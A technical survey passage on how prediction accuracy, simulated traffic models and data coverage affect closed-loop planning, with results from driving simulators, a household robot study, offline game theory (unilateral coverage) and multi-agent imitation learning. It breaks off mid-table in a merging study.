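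The study used ten predictors, ranging from one that assumes everyone keeps a constant speed to large neural networks, and trained the learned ones on scenes from a traffic simulator. The driving tests used the same simulator, so differences between simulated and real traffic could not explain the results. Two networks were too slow to drive with, which left eight predictors for these tests. Each was tested with a simple planner that steers clear of predicted positions and a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions. Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios, with a driving score that combined safety, speed and smoothness.

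Tran and colleagues measured error as the average distance between predicted and actual positions. They computed static error on recordings and dynamic error on the drives themselves, so the two correspond to $L_{\pi_0}(\theta_0)$ and $L_{\pi_1}(\theta_0)$, with distance in place of log loss. Static error did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, predictors with higher static error tended to produce better driving, but that trend was not significant either. Dynamic error correlated strongly with the driving score for both planners, with lower error accompanying better driving.

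By one calculation, the dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the mismatch between static accuracy and driving with the simple planner, and 70% with the sophisticated one. These percentages are based on changes in a correlation coefficient, which were 0.77 out of a possible 1.00 for the simple planner and 1.16 out of a possible 1.65 for the sophisticated one. The shares overlap with those of other factors, since scoring the best of several predictions instead of a single one improved the simple planner's correlation by 0.70. Each correlation is based on only eight predictors. Dynamic error also depends partly on the driving, since a car that forces others to brake suddenly creates situations that are harder to predict.

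Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-speed predictor, which takes a thousandth of a second, scored 0.753, while one that looks up similar past trajectories, which takes 0.22 seconds, scored 0.526. With thirty times as long to plan, a small neural network overtook the constant-speed predictor, 0.766 to 0.761.

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar comparison with stronger predictors. They trained three neural networks, and a smaller version of each, on four collections of recorded driving. They then tested them in 50 interactive driving scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of real driving logs. The simple planner considered only the most probable prediction, while the contingency planner prepared for several. Error in the table is the average distance, in metres, between the actual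 path and the closest of six predicted paths.

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Error on recordings | Error while driving | Driving score, simple planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
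| Autobot | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.580 | 0.805 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and is slightly less accurate, but it led to equally good driving with the simple planner and better driving with the contingency planner. The margin with the contingency planner is thin, with collisions in four scenes (8%) for MTR and one (2%) for MTR-Mini. The choice of planner made a bigger difference than the choice of network. Even a predictor given the recorded future scored only 0.746 with the simple planner, less than any of the six networks scored with the contingency planner.

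Accuracy still mattered somewhat. With the contingency planner, predictors that extrapolated each road user's current motion did worst, at 0.748. Among the other predictors, driving was about equally good until errors passed roughly 1.3 metres. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the simple planner drove worse when predictions changed abruptly from one moment to the next, because the car kept changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found little such effect, but they used different planners.

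The other road users in these 50 scenes replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this so that every predictor would face the same traffic, but it means the study doesn't measure how the car influences others. The rise in error between the recordings and the drives therefore can't come from reactions to the car. They attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the scenes they picked. A predictor that correctly expected a real driver to make room for the car would lose accuracy in this test, because replayed drivers don't react to the car.

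### How the choice of simulated traffic changes the results

The ranking of whole planners can reverse between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that a planner called PDM-Open scored 86 out of 100 for matching the recorded human driver's actions, but 54 when it drove. A related planner, PDM-Closed, scored 44 for matching the human and 92 for driving. PDM-Open takes no account of other cars. It uses only the route and the car's own recent movement, which are often enough to predict where a human will drive next.

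A closed-loop score also depends on how the other simulated cars behave. In nuPlan, they can either replay the log or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps a car at a sensible distance from the one in front. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced a planner trained by trial and error in the simulator, reports that planners trained by imitation did reasonably well in replayed traffic but had difficulty when the traffic reacted, even with a model as simple as IDM.

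Cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) ignore vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so they can't make room for a merging vehicle. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced them with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, and tested 14 planners and baselines in both kinds of traffic. On a standard set of 1,090 scenes, nearly every score fell, by up to eight points, but the ranking hardly changed. The ranking changed a lot in ten lane-change scenes with dense traffic, where the planner DTPP dropped from 73 to 24 and from second place to ninth. Two others fell from 61 to 0. A basic planner that follows the IDM formula lost only ten points and came first with 53.

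Part of this looks like planners exploiting a wrong agent model. On the standard scenes, the learned planners' scores fell most on measures that depend on other drivers, such as progress and time to collision, and changed less on staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which inflates scores. The planner CaRL is the clearest case because it learned by driving among IDM cars, so its driving is close to a best response to them. In dense lane changes, its score fell from 66 to 29 when SMART controlled the traffic instead. But its score rose in light and medium traffic, and some planners that had never trained against IDM fell further in dense traffic, so exploitation can't be the whole explanation.

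A wrong agent model can also make a planner look worse than it is. Several planners did better at lane changes and turns when the surrounding cars were simulated with SMART rather than IDM. SMART cars respond to a merging vehicle, while IDM cars carry on until the vehicle is directly in front of them and then brake hard.

SMART reproduced recorded paths with an average error of 0.75 metres, against 9.6 for IDM, and did better on a standard measure of realism. These results are a reason to prefer SMART, but both measures compare it with recordings and don't show how people would react to these particular planners. Another learned traffic model reversed the ranking of two planners. On a set of hard scenes, Hagedorn and colleagues scored PDM-Closed at 74 and PlanTF, an imitation-trained planner, at 58. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used traffic generated by a diffusion model on its hard scenes, and PlanTF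 scored 73 to PDM-Closed's 67. Scores also depend on how the surrounding traffic drives. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one planner's score ranged from about 38 to 10 across different kinds of traffic and was lowest among cautious drivers.

### Drift without adaptation

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) used a simulated home to separate drift in the situations from adaptation by the user. Their robots learn a household's routine and move objects before anybody asks, such as putting out a cereal bowl in the morning. Two existing methods had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 on recorded routines, where a score of 1 means that the robot does everything useful and nothing else.

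Patel and Chernova then let the robots act. One simulated user followed the recorded routine, skipping whatever the robot had already done and fetching objects from wherever it had put them. With this user, the first method's score fell to 0.264 and the second's to 0.296. A language model determined whether the other simulated user accepted a robot's action, undid it or moved the object somewhere else. With that user, the first method scored 0.216 and the second 0.002. Most of the first method's decline therefore happened even with a user who never adapted. One misplaced object led to further mistakes, and the robots retrained every five days on data that included those mistakes.

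The open-loop and closed-loop figures aren't quite on the same scale. Even a robot that knew the user's future moves scored only 0.651 with the scripted user and 0.617 with the language model, because it couldn't get ahead of several moves in quick succession. The second method's failure is clear without comparing the two figures, because with the language-model user it added more work than it saved, by an amount equal to 160% of the actions the user would have taken alone. No real people took part, so we don't know how often residents would undo a robot's work.

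### Realistic models and useful training partners

Jiang and colleagues found that realism is a poor guide to a model's value as a training partner for a robot in two tasks, motorway driving and taking an object from a person's hand. This is an example of *objective mismatch*, the term in model-based reinforcement learning for choosing a model by a measure that differs from the model's purpose.

For driving, Jiang and colleagues built eight models of the surrounding drivers. Three (Gipps, Krauß and IDM) use traffic formulas fitted to recordings from German motorways, each with a standard rule for changing lanes. Three are neural networks trained by behaviour cloning: a plain network (MLP), one that outputs a mixture of likely actions (MDN), and one that also takes recent history into account (Attention). The other two accelerate and steer at random. They let each model drive in a simulator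 and compared its speeds, accelerations, following distances and relative speeds with the human data. In the last column of the table, a lower number means a closer match.

| Driver model | Crash rate (%) | Rate of leaving the road (%) | Average difference from human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| MLP clone | 63.13 | 75.36 | 0.03 |
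| MDN clone | 49.35 | 41.17 | 0.10 |
| Attention clone | 44.60 | 4.99 | 0.15 |
| Random | 90.75 | 52.24 | 0.05 |
| Random, wider steering | 98.17 | 87.16 | 0.06 |

The clones learned from about 1.7 million recorded moments of ordinary driving but crashed in 45% to 63% of runs. Compounding error would produce this pattern, because the recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from dangerous situations. A clone that drifts into one therefore has little to imitate. The formulas, which have a built-in rule for slowing down, almost never crashed.

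The measure in the last column, though, ranks the worst of the clones as the most humanlike of the eight drivers, and it ranks cars that steer at random above all three formulas. It compares how often each speed or following distance occurs overall, so it doesn't capture whether a driver brakes at the right moment.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a driving policy against each model and tested every policy against all eight types of driver, with the test drivers fitted to separate recordings. They did the same with six models of the person handing over an object. Three of these models ignore the position of the robot's hand. One makes a smooth straight reach, one makes an elliptical reach, and one uses movements learned from individual demonstrations. The other three are neural networks that react to the robot.

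The test of a realism metric was how well a policy performed after training against the model that the metric ranked highest. The score was regret, which is 0 if that model was the best training partner and 1 if it was the worst. One metric, the average difference from human behaviour, had a regret of 0.00 in driving and 1.00 in the handover task. Its top-ranked model in driving was the MLP clone, which crashed in 63% of runs but was the best training partner of the eight, or within rounding of it. In the handover task, its top choice was the movements learned from demonstrations, which looked among the most human but were the worst training partner.

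This model doesn't react to the robot, but that alone doesn't explain the latter result. Another metric had a regret of only 0.07 even though it consistently picked the elliptical reach, which doesn't react either.

Other metrics were just as unreliable. Jiang and colleagues computed several of them on compressed descriptions of each trajectory and varied the compression. One was Fréchet distance, a common measure of how closely generated data resembles real data. In driving, selecting by Fréchet distance gave a regret between 0.00 and 0.85, depending on the size of the compression network. In the handover task, it led to the worst partner every time. Some metrics did well in one task with one kind of compression, but a developer could not know which to trust without first training and testing the policies.

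Training against the same type of driver used in testing did not always give the best results. When tested among IDM drivers, the policy trained against IDM received an average reward of 26.9, less than policies trained against five of the other models. Policies trained with clones did fairly well among the orderly formula-based drivers, but policies trained with formula-based drivers did poorly among clones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic drivers give a policy useful practice with difficult situations, as long as their behaviour keeps some structure; policies trained against the random drivers did badly.

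The IDM result reflects how the policy was trained. By definition, no policy can do better against the test drivers than a best response to them, so the policy trained against IDM must have fallen short of one. Either 40,000 training steps were too few, or the drivers in training and testing had been fitted to different recordings. Longer training might close the gap, but the choice of training partner would still matter to a developer with a limited budget.

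A more serious limitation is that all the test drivers are simulated too. A policy's overall score is its average reward across all eight types of driver, of which three are crash-prone clones and two move at random. This rewards policies that can survive strange driving, and it may favour training with clones simply because the test includes so many of them. The training partners could rank differently among real motorway drivers, who rarely crash. The experiment is better evidence against the metrics than for any particular partner, because a developer who relied on the metrics would sometimes have picked the worst model available, even for a test made up of the same kinds of model.

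## What the data must cover when the other side may deviate

A planner that trusts its model tends to choose plans that the model overrates, but it can avoid this by scoring each plan cautiously. Suppose it can compute a low estimate $\underline{J}(p)$ of each plan's value, which is never above the true value $J(p)$ and falls short of it by at most $w(p)$. The shortfall is small for plans that the data cover well. If $\hat p$ is the plan with the highest low estimate and $p_c$ is any other plan, then

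$$J(\hat p) \;\ge\; \underline{J}(\hat p) \;\ge\; \underline{J}(p_c) \;\ge\; J(p_c) - w(p_c).$$

The planner therefore does about as well as any plan that the data cover well, even if there are little data on other plans. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) review earlier results showing that data covering one good policy are enough for a single learner in a fixed environment. This condition is called *single-policy coverage*.

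If the second agent's policy is fixed, the ego agent can treat it as part of the environment, and the problem is the same as with a single agent. The car that always waited can therefore learn a policy from its log that does about as well as waiting.

The requirement grows if the other agent may choose its best reply to whatever the ego agent does. Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the ego agent's expected total payoff. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, and its payoff $V^*$ is the value of the game. The *exploitability* of an ego policy is what it loses, relative to that value, against its worst-case opponent:

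$$V^* - \min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma).$$

A learner can aim for low exploitability without predicting what a particular opponent will do, but it must know the payoffs and the game's dynamics well enough to work out how any opponent could exploit it.

### Covering one-sided deviations

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked how much of a game a fixed log must contain for a learner to find an equilibrium. Under *single-policy coverage*, the log includes whatever happens when both sides play their equilibrium policies, $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$. *Unilateral coverage* adds whatever can happen when only one side deviates, so the log must cover every pair $(\pi,\sigma^*)$ and every pair $(\pi^*,\sigma)$. Under *uniform coverage*, the log includes every pair of actions in every situation.

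In a one-step game with ten actions a side and an equilibrium at one pair of actions, covering only the equilibrium requires 1 pair, covering unilateral deviations as well requires 19, and full coverage requires 100. If both sides randomize over all their actions at equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires as many pairs as full coverage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium uses all three actions, so unilateral coverage requires all nine pairs.

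It also matters how often each pair appears. Let $d_{\pi,\sigma}(s,a,b)$ be how often situation $s$ and actions $a$ and $b$ come up together under a pair of policies, and $d_D(s,a,b)$ how often they come up in the log. Unilateral coverage holds if

$$C^* = \max\left\{\sup_{\pi,s,a,b}\frac{d_{\pi,\sigma^*}(s,a,b)}{d_D(s,a,b)},\;\; \sup_{\sigma,s,a,b}\frac{d_{\pi^*,\sigma}(s,a,b)}{d_D(s,a,b)}\right\}$$

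is finite, counting $0/0$ as 0. If the game has several equilibria, one with a finite $C^*$ is enough. In the ten-action game, a log split evenly over the 19 pairs gives $C^* = 19$. If one of those pairs makes up only a thousandth of the log, $C^*$ is at least 1,000, and if the pair is missing, $C^*$ is infinite.

Given unilateral coverage, Cui and Du's algorithm finds a pair of policies whose total exploitability is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^* S A B H^3/n}$, where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions on each side, $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of recorded games. In a closely related setting, Yan and colleagues replaced the product $AB$ with the sum $A+B$ and proved that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 actions on each side, this change reduces the factor from 10,000 to 200.

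### Different games with the same log

A small game shows why data that covers only the equilibrium may not be enough. The ego agent chooses Up or Down to maximize a payoff, and the other agent chooses Left or Right to minimize it.

| Actions | Payoff in game A | Payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 |
| Up, Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down, Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down, Right | 0 | 0 |

In game A, the ego agent does better with Up and the other agent does better with Left, whatever the opponent plays, so the equilibrium is Up and Left. In game B both preferences reverse, so the equilibrium is Down and Right. Suppose game A is the real one and the log contains 10,000 rounds of its equilibrium, each paying 0. The same actions would produce the same log in game B, so the ego agent cannot tell from the log which game it is in. If it plays Up with probability $p$, its exploitability is $1-p$ in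 game A and $p$ in game B, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 in one of the games.

If the log also contained a payoff of 1 for Up against Right and −1 for Down against Left, those two entries would be enough to show that neither side can gain by deviating alone from Up and Left. The payoff for Down against Right would not matter.

There is a loophole in this example, though. If someone guarantees that the recorded players were at an equilibrium, the ego agent can simply copy them and play Up. Cui and Du's own counterexample closes the loophole by putting two candidate equilibria in the log:

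| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Down | 0 or 1 (not in the log) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is Up and Left if the missing payoff is 0, and Down and Right if it is 1. The log covers the equilibrium in both cases, but the learner can't determine which case it is in. The best both sides can do is toss a coin, which gives each an exploitability of 0.125, for a total of 0.25. Cui and Du prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower total, no matter how much data it has.

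Only one pair of actions is missing here, and in both versions of the game that pair is a deviation by one side from the equilibrium. Unilateral coverage is thus necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that no weaker condition on the log works for every game. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the condition to games where the learner sees people's preferences between outcomes instead of payoffs, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games with private information.

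The result is a problem for anyone who learns from recordings of strong players, because they avoid the bad moves whose consequences the learner needs to see. Bard's poker program had a related problem when it explored with a near-equilibrium strategy.

### When fewer deviations are enough

Unilateral coverage treats tempting and disastrous deviations alike. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) give a method that needs less data on the disastrous ones. For each candidate pair of policies, it computes the highest payoff that any one-sided deviation could plausibly earn, given the data, and subtracts the lowest payoff the player could plausibly earn by not deviating. It then chooses the pair with the smallest difference. A deviation stops affecting the choice once its highest plausible payoff is too low to tempt anyone, which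 can happen long before the learner knows the deviation's actual payoff precisely.

In their example, each side has three actions. The equilibrium pays 0.5, and a side that deviates alone gets 0.25 less. Suppose the equilibrium makes up half the log, each of the four deviations makes up a thousandth, and the error must be at most 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee based on unilateral coverage requires about $1/(0.001 \times 0.01^2)$, or ten million, records. Zhang and colleagues' analysis requires about a thousand to rule out the deviations and about $1/(0.5 \times 0.01^2)$, or 20,000, to estimate the equilibrium payoff, so roughly 20,000 are enough.

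If the most promising deviation has little data, the guarantee can rely on a better-covered one instead, with the apparent difference in payoff added to the error. But a deviation that is absent from the log is still assigned the highest payoff the game allows, so in the worst case the learner still needs unilateral coverage. The result also covers only the amount of data needed, not computing time, since the method has to compare every candidate policy.

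Before training, an engineer cannot directly check unilateral coverage, because its definition refers to an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this circular and defines coverage around a known reference policy instead. The circularity is less of a problem after training, because the difference that Zhang and colleagues minimise is, apart from modelling error, an upper limit on what anyone could gain by deviating. A small value is therefore good evidence that the policies are safe. If the value is large, either the policies are bad or the log contains too little data to tell.

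An engineer who compares models of a game by how well they predict the recorded pairs of policies could easily choose one that is wrong about deviations. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) therefore also scores each model on cases where one agent has switched policies and the others have not.

### Copying experts in front of strategic agents

The learners discussed so far could observe payoffs. In multi-agent imitation learning, the log contains only the experts' actions, and the learner tries to copy all the experts at once. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an older app's recommendations. Some drivers follow every recommendation, while others ignore it if another route would get them home faster.

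Write $E$ for the expert's recommendations and $L$ for the learner's. Let $J_i(L)$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff if everyone follows $L$, and $J_i(L,\phi)$ its payoff if it alone deviates according to some rule $\phi$. The *value gap* measures how much worse off an obedient agent is under the learner than under the expert:

$$\max_i\,[J_i(E) - J_i(L)].$$

The *regret* of $L$ is the most that any agent could gain by deviating, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's:

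$$R(L) = \max_{i,\phi}\,[J_i(L,\phi) - J_i(L)], \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(L) - R(E).$$

A perfect copy of the recorded behaviour has no value gap but can have a very large regret gap. For example, suppose two players play 100 rounds. Each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. The experts cooperate until somebody cheats, then always cheat. Since nobody cheats first, the recordings show 100 rounds of cooperation and no retaliation. A copy that cooperates in every round matches the recordings exactly.

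Against an expert, a player can gain at most 2, by cheating in the last round. Against the copy, the player can cheat in all 100 rounds and earn 500 instead of 300, a gain of 200. The regret gap is $200 - 2 = 198$, and with 200 rounds it would be 398. Tang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game even though the learner visits the same situations as the expert and acts identically in them.

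They locate the problem by splitting the gain from deviating into three parts:

$$J_i(L,\phi) - J_i(L) = [J_i(L,\phi) - J_i(E,\phi)] + [J_i(E,\phi) - J_i(E)] + [J_i(E) - J_i(L)].$$

For a player who always cheats, the three brackets are $500-104 = 396$, $104-300 = -196$ and $300-300 = 0$, which add up to 200. The last bracket is the ordinary value gap, which copying can reduce to zero. The middle one depends only on the expert. The first depends on how the learner and the expert would respond after a deviation, which the recordings don't show.

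A small value gap may be enough if the other agents never look for a profitable deviation. Relying on it is less safe for a car that drives the same streets every day, because other drivers can learn its policy and exploit it, like the drivers who learned that a merging car always brakes.

### Asking the expert, or covering more states

A simulator alone isn't enough, because it can show which situations a deviation leads to but not what the expert would do there. Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. MALICE needs nothing from the expert beyond the recordings, but it assumes that the expert visits every situation with probability at least $\beta$. It runs the learner's current policy under each possible deviation, in a simulator or the real environment, and gives more weight to recorded situations that the deviations make common. BLADES doesn't need that assumption, but it simulates every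 possible deviation and needs an expert to say what they would recommend in the situations that result.

Both keep the regret gap to the order of $\epsilon uH$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the situations that deviations reach and $u$ is the largest loss that one mistake can cause. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the experts visit every situation, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of $1/\beta$, which can grow exponentially with the length of the game. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out that these guarantees describe how errors spread, not how many demonstrations a learner needs.

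Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, gave the first such numbers, for two-player zero-sum games with experts who play a Nash equilibrium. They also noted that the running time of MALICE and BLADES grows exponentially with the number of situations, because both methods go through all possible deviations. Behaviour cloning works if the recordings include the situations that arise when one side plays its best reply to the clone and the other plays like the expert, so the experts don't have to visit every situation. If the recordings don't cover best replies to the experts themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can succeed in every game, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions change the situation.

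Their remedy is again to query the expert, but more selectively than BLADES does. MAIL-BRO repeatedly computes a best reply to the current copy, plays the two against each other and queries the expert on what to do in a situation that comes up. MURMAIL is for cases where nobody can compute best replies. It trains an opponent to steer the game towards situations where the copy and the expert disagree most. In a small test game whose recordings lacked the crucial situations, behaviour cloning failed, but MURMAIL still reduced exploitability. When the recordings covered those situations, cloning could need much less expert data than MURMAIL.

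That left open whether covering best replies to the experts is enough. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows that it isn't, using a game with three situations. The second player chooses between a situation where the payoff is zero and one where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours the first player. Against an expert, the second player has no reason to choose matching pennies, so the recordings never show how the expert plays it. A copy of the expert may play it badly, and then the second player can gain by choosing it. The recordings therefore have to cover best replies to any policy the learner might end up with, which brings the requirement close to Cui and Du's unilateral coverage.

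The same paper introduces MAIL-WARM, which relies on the expert throughout. In a warm-up phase, one side learns how to reach each situation while the expert plays the other side. The method then uses what it learned to reach those situations and collect the expert's actions there. The table compares the methods by their assumptions and by how the amount of expert data they need grows as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

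| Method | Questions to the expert | What the recordings must cover | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | Situations reached by a best reply to any policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MALICE | None | Every situation | Not specified |
| BLADES | Yes | No requirement | Not specified |
| MAIL-BRO | Yes, plus a way to compute best replies | No requirement | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| MURMAIL | Yes | No requirement | $1/\varepsilon^8$ |
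| MAIL-WARM | Yes | No requirement | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

Halving the error takes 256 times as much expert data with MURMAIL but only four times as much with MAIL-WARM. In practice, finding an expert to ask is the harder problem. A game-playing program can answer millions of questions about unusual positions, but a human driver would have to judge what to do in traffic situations that careful drivers never get into. The theory also assumes that the driver's answer matches what they would really do.

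In some games, the learner needs neither to question the experts nor to have data covering deviations. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) considers experts whose policies are each the best choice whatever the others do. If every player is an imperfect copy of such an expert, a player's most profitable deviation is to switch to the expert's own policy, which mostly leads to situations the data already covers. With $n$ players and an average copying error of $\epsilon$ in the situations the experts reach, no player can gain more than $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step's payoff relative to the step before. For two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this limit is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20.

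In most interactions, though, the best action depends on what the other side will do, as when a driver decides whether to force a merge. For these, Bergerault and colleagues add a term to the limit to account for how far a player's best reply can move when the others' policies change slightly. In some games, a tiny copying error moves the best reply as far as possible, even though a perfect copy would be safe. They expect best replies to move more gradually if players also get a reward for keeping their actions somewhat random.

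## Recorded, on-policy and exploratory data compared

An engineer who knows which situations the data must cover still has to decide how to record them. Old logs cost little and put nobody at risk, but they contain only what earlier policies did. Recordings of people driving among people include merges that a cautious robot never attempts. However, those drivers may have reacted to things the cameras missed, and people may treat a robot differently from another person. On-policy data come from the situations that the current model leads the ego agent into, so they expose the model's present mistakes, but collecting them requires letting an unfinished policy drive.

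Exploratory data come from actions that the planner would not have chosen. The ego agent can choose these actions at random or according to a design. Random choices also prevent confounding, as when the safety driver decided each merge by tossing a coin, but they can be dangerous on a road. Many methods mix data from several sources, and the proportions affect the results.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, combines recorded and on-policy data. Ross and colleagues designed it for imitation learning, and it works as follows:

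1. An expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The learner's policy takes control, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The expert can also take control at random for part of step 2, as long as the expert's average share of control shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

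As before, let $T$ be the length of the task and $u$ the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy on all the situations visited in $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the learned policies has a total cost no higher than the expert's plus $uT\epsilon_N$ and a constant. For behaviour cloning, the corresponding limit on the extra cost is $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u = 5$, the limit is 1,000 for cloning, as bad as failing at every step, and 5 plus the constant for DAgger.

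The guarantee is only useful if $\epsilon_N$ is small. If the learner can't represent a policy that matches the expert in all the situations visited, further rounds won't help.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on the person's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15 rounds.

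In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained on its recordings often got stuck against obstacles, where the program had never been. DAgger's policy reached those places during training and learned to get out of them. It travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert also took control part of the time during training, with a probability that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, the early policies made the on-policy data repetitive by filling it with examples of Mario stuck in the same spot.

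### Why a model also needs exploration data

An engineer can use a similar loop to fit an agent model. The ego agent drives with its current policy, the other driver responds, and each response becomes a training example. No expert has to label the examples, because the other driver's response is the correct label. But the response shows only how the driver reacted to what the ego agent did. It doesn't show whether a different plan would have worked better, whereas an expert in imitation learning also shows what the learner should do.

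Ross and Bagnell dealt with this in their version of DAgger for learned models. It uses an *exploration distribution* $\nu$, a fixed source of situations and actions such as human demonstrations or an existing controller with added noise. In every round, half of the new data come from $\nu$ and half from the current policy. The engineer refits the model to all the data so far, and a planner computes the next policy.

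Both halves are necessary. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J$ its value according to the model. If the planner chooses $\hat\pi$ and some other policy $\pi'$ would have been better, the loss is

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi')] + [\hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative if the planner finds the best policy under the model. The last bracket is large if the model overestimates how well the chosen policy performs. On-policy data correct this error because the ego agent follows that policy and observes the result. The first bracket is large if the model underestimates how well the alternative performs. On-policy data don't correct this error because the ego agent never tries the alternative, so data showing that it works must come from another source.

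Ross and Bagnell's bounds put numbers on this. For a policy $\pi$, let $c(\pi)$ be the largest ratio between how often a situation and action come up under $\pi$ and how often they come up under $\nu$. If an engineer collects one batch from $\nu$ and never updates it, the loss is at most

$$\frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\,K\epsilon,$$

plus any error by the planner, where $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on the data and $K$ depends on the range of costs and on how far ahead the task looks. With the iterative method, the corresponding limit for the best policy in the sequence is $c(\pi')\,K\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now averaged over the mixed data from all rounds.

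The difference can be large. Suppose that $c(\pi') = 2$ for a good merging policy, but the planner picks a policy that spends 20% of its time in close gaps, which make up 0.1% of the exploration data. Then $c(\hat\pi)$ is at least 200. For the same prediction error, the multiplier is at least 101 with a single batch and 2 with the iterative method. An engineer using a single batch can't know which policy the planner will choose, so the safest option is often to explore all situations evenly, which becomes impractical as their number grows.

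The remaining factor $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, so the choice of $\nu$ matters. The best exploration data come from states that good policies visit. The method still doesn't guarantee a good model, since $\epsilon$ will be large if nothing in the model class fits the combined data, but the engineer can then see the poor fit.

Ross and Bagnell tested this with a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle with its nose pointing inward. They tried exploration data from small random deviations around the desired path, from an expert controller, and from the same controller with noise. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three, but training on a single batch worked with only one of them in each version of the hovering task. An earlier method, which used expert data in the first round and only on-policy data afterwards, improved at first and then levelled off.

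With equal amounts of data in each round, the expert's share in that earlier method falls to 2% after 50 rounds. The helicopter models were linear and couldn't fit all the data, so they fitted the on-policy data, which made up the rest, more closely. A more flexible model might make better use of a small share of expert data. All these guarantees also assume that the other agent doesn't adapt between rounds.

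### The merging study

Swamy and colleagues compared the sources of data in the task of merging past the trucks, where the ego agent's influence on another driver determines the outcome. The best plan is to move in front of the driver, who will slow down. The simulated driver plans five steps ahead.

After the initial training on a driver alone on the road, Swamy and colleagues gave the agent models different kinds of interaction data. The off-policy recordings showed the driver near a car moving at constant speed. For the on-policy data, the ego car alternated between driving with its current model and refitting it. The idealised data mixed on-policy data with recordings of a car that knew exactly how the driver would respond and followed the best plan. Swamy and colleagues also tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and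 error without predicting the driver.

| Learner | Interaction data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind model | Off-policy | Merged in front from the start and improved with more data |
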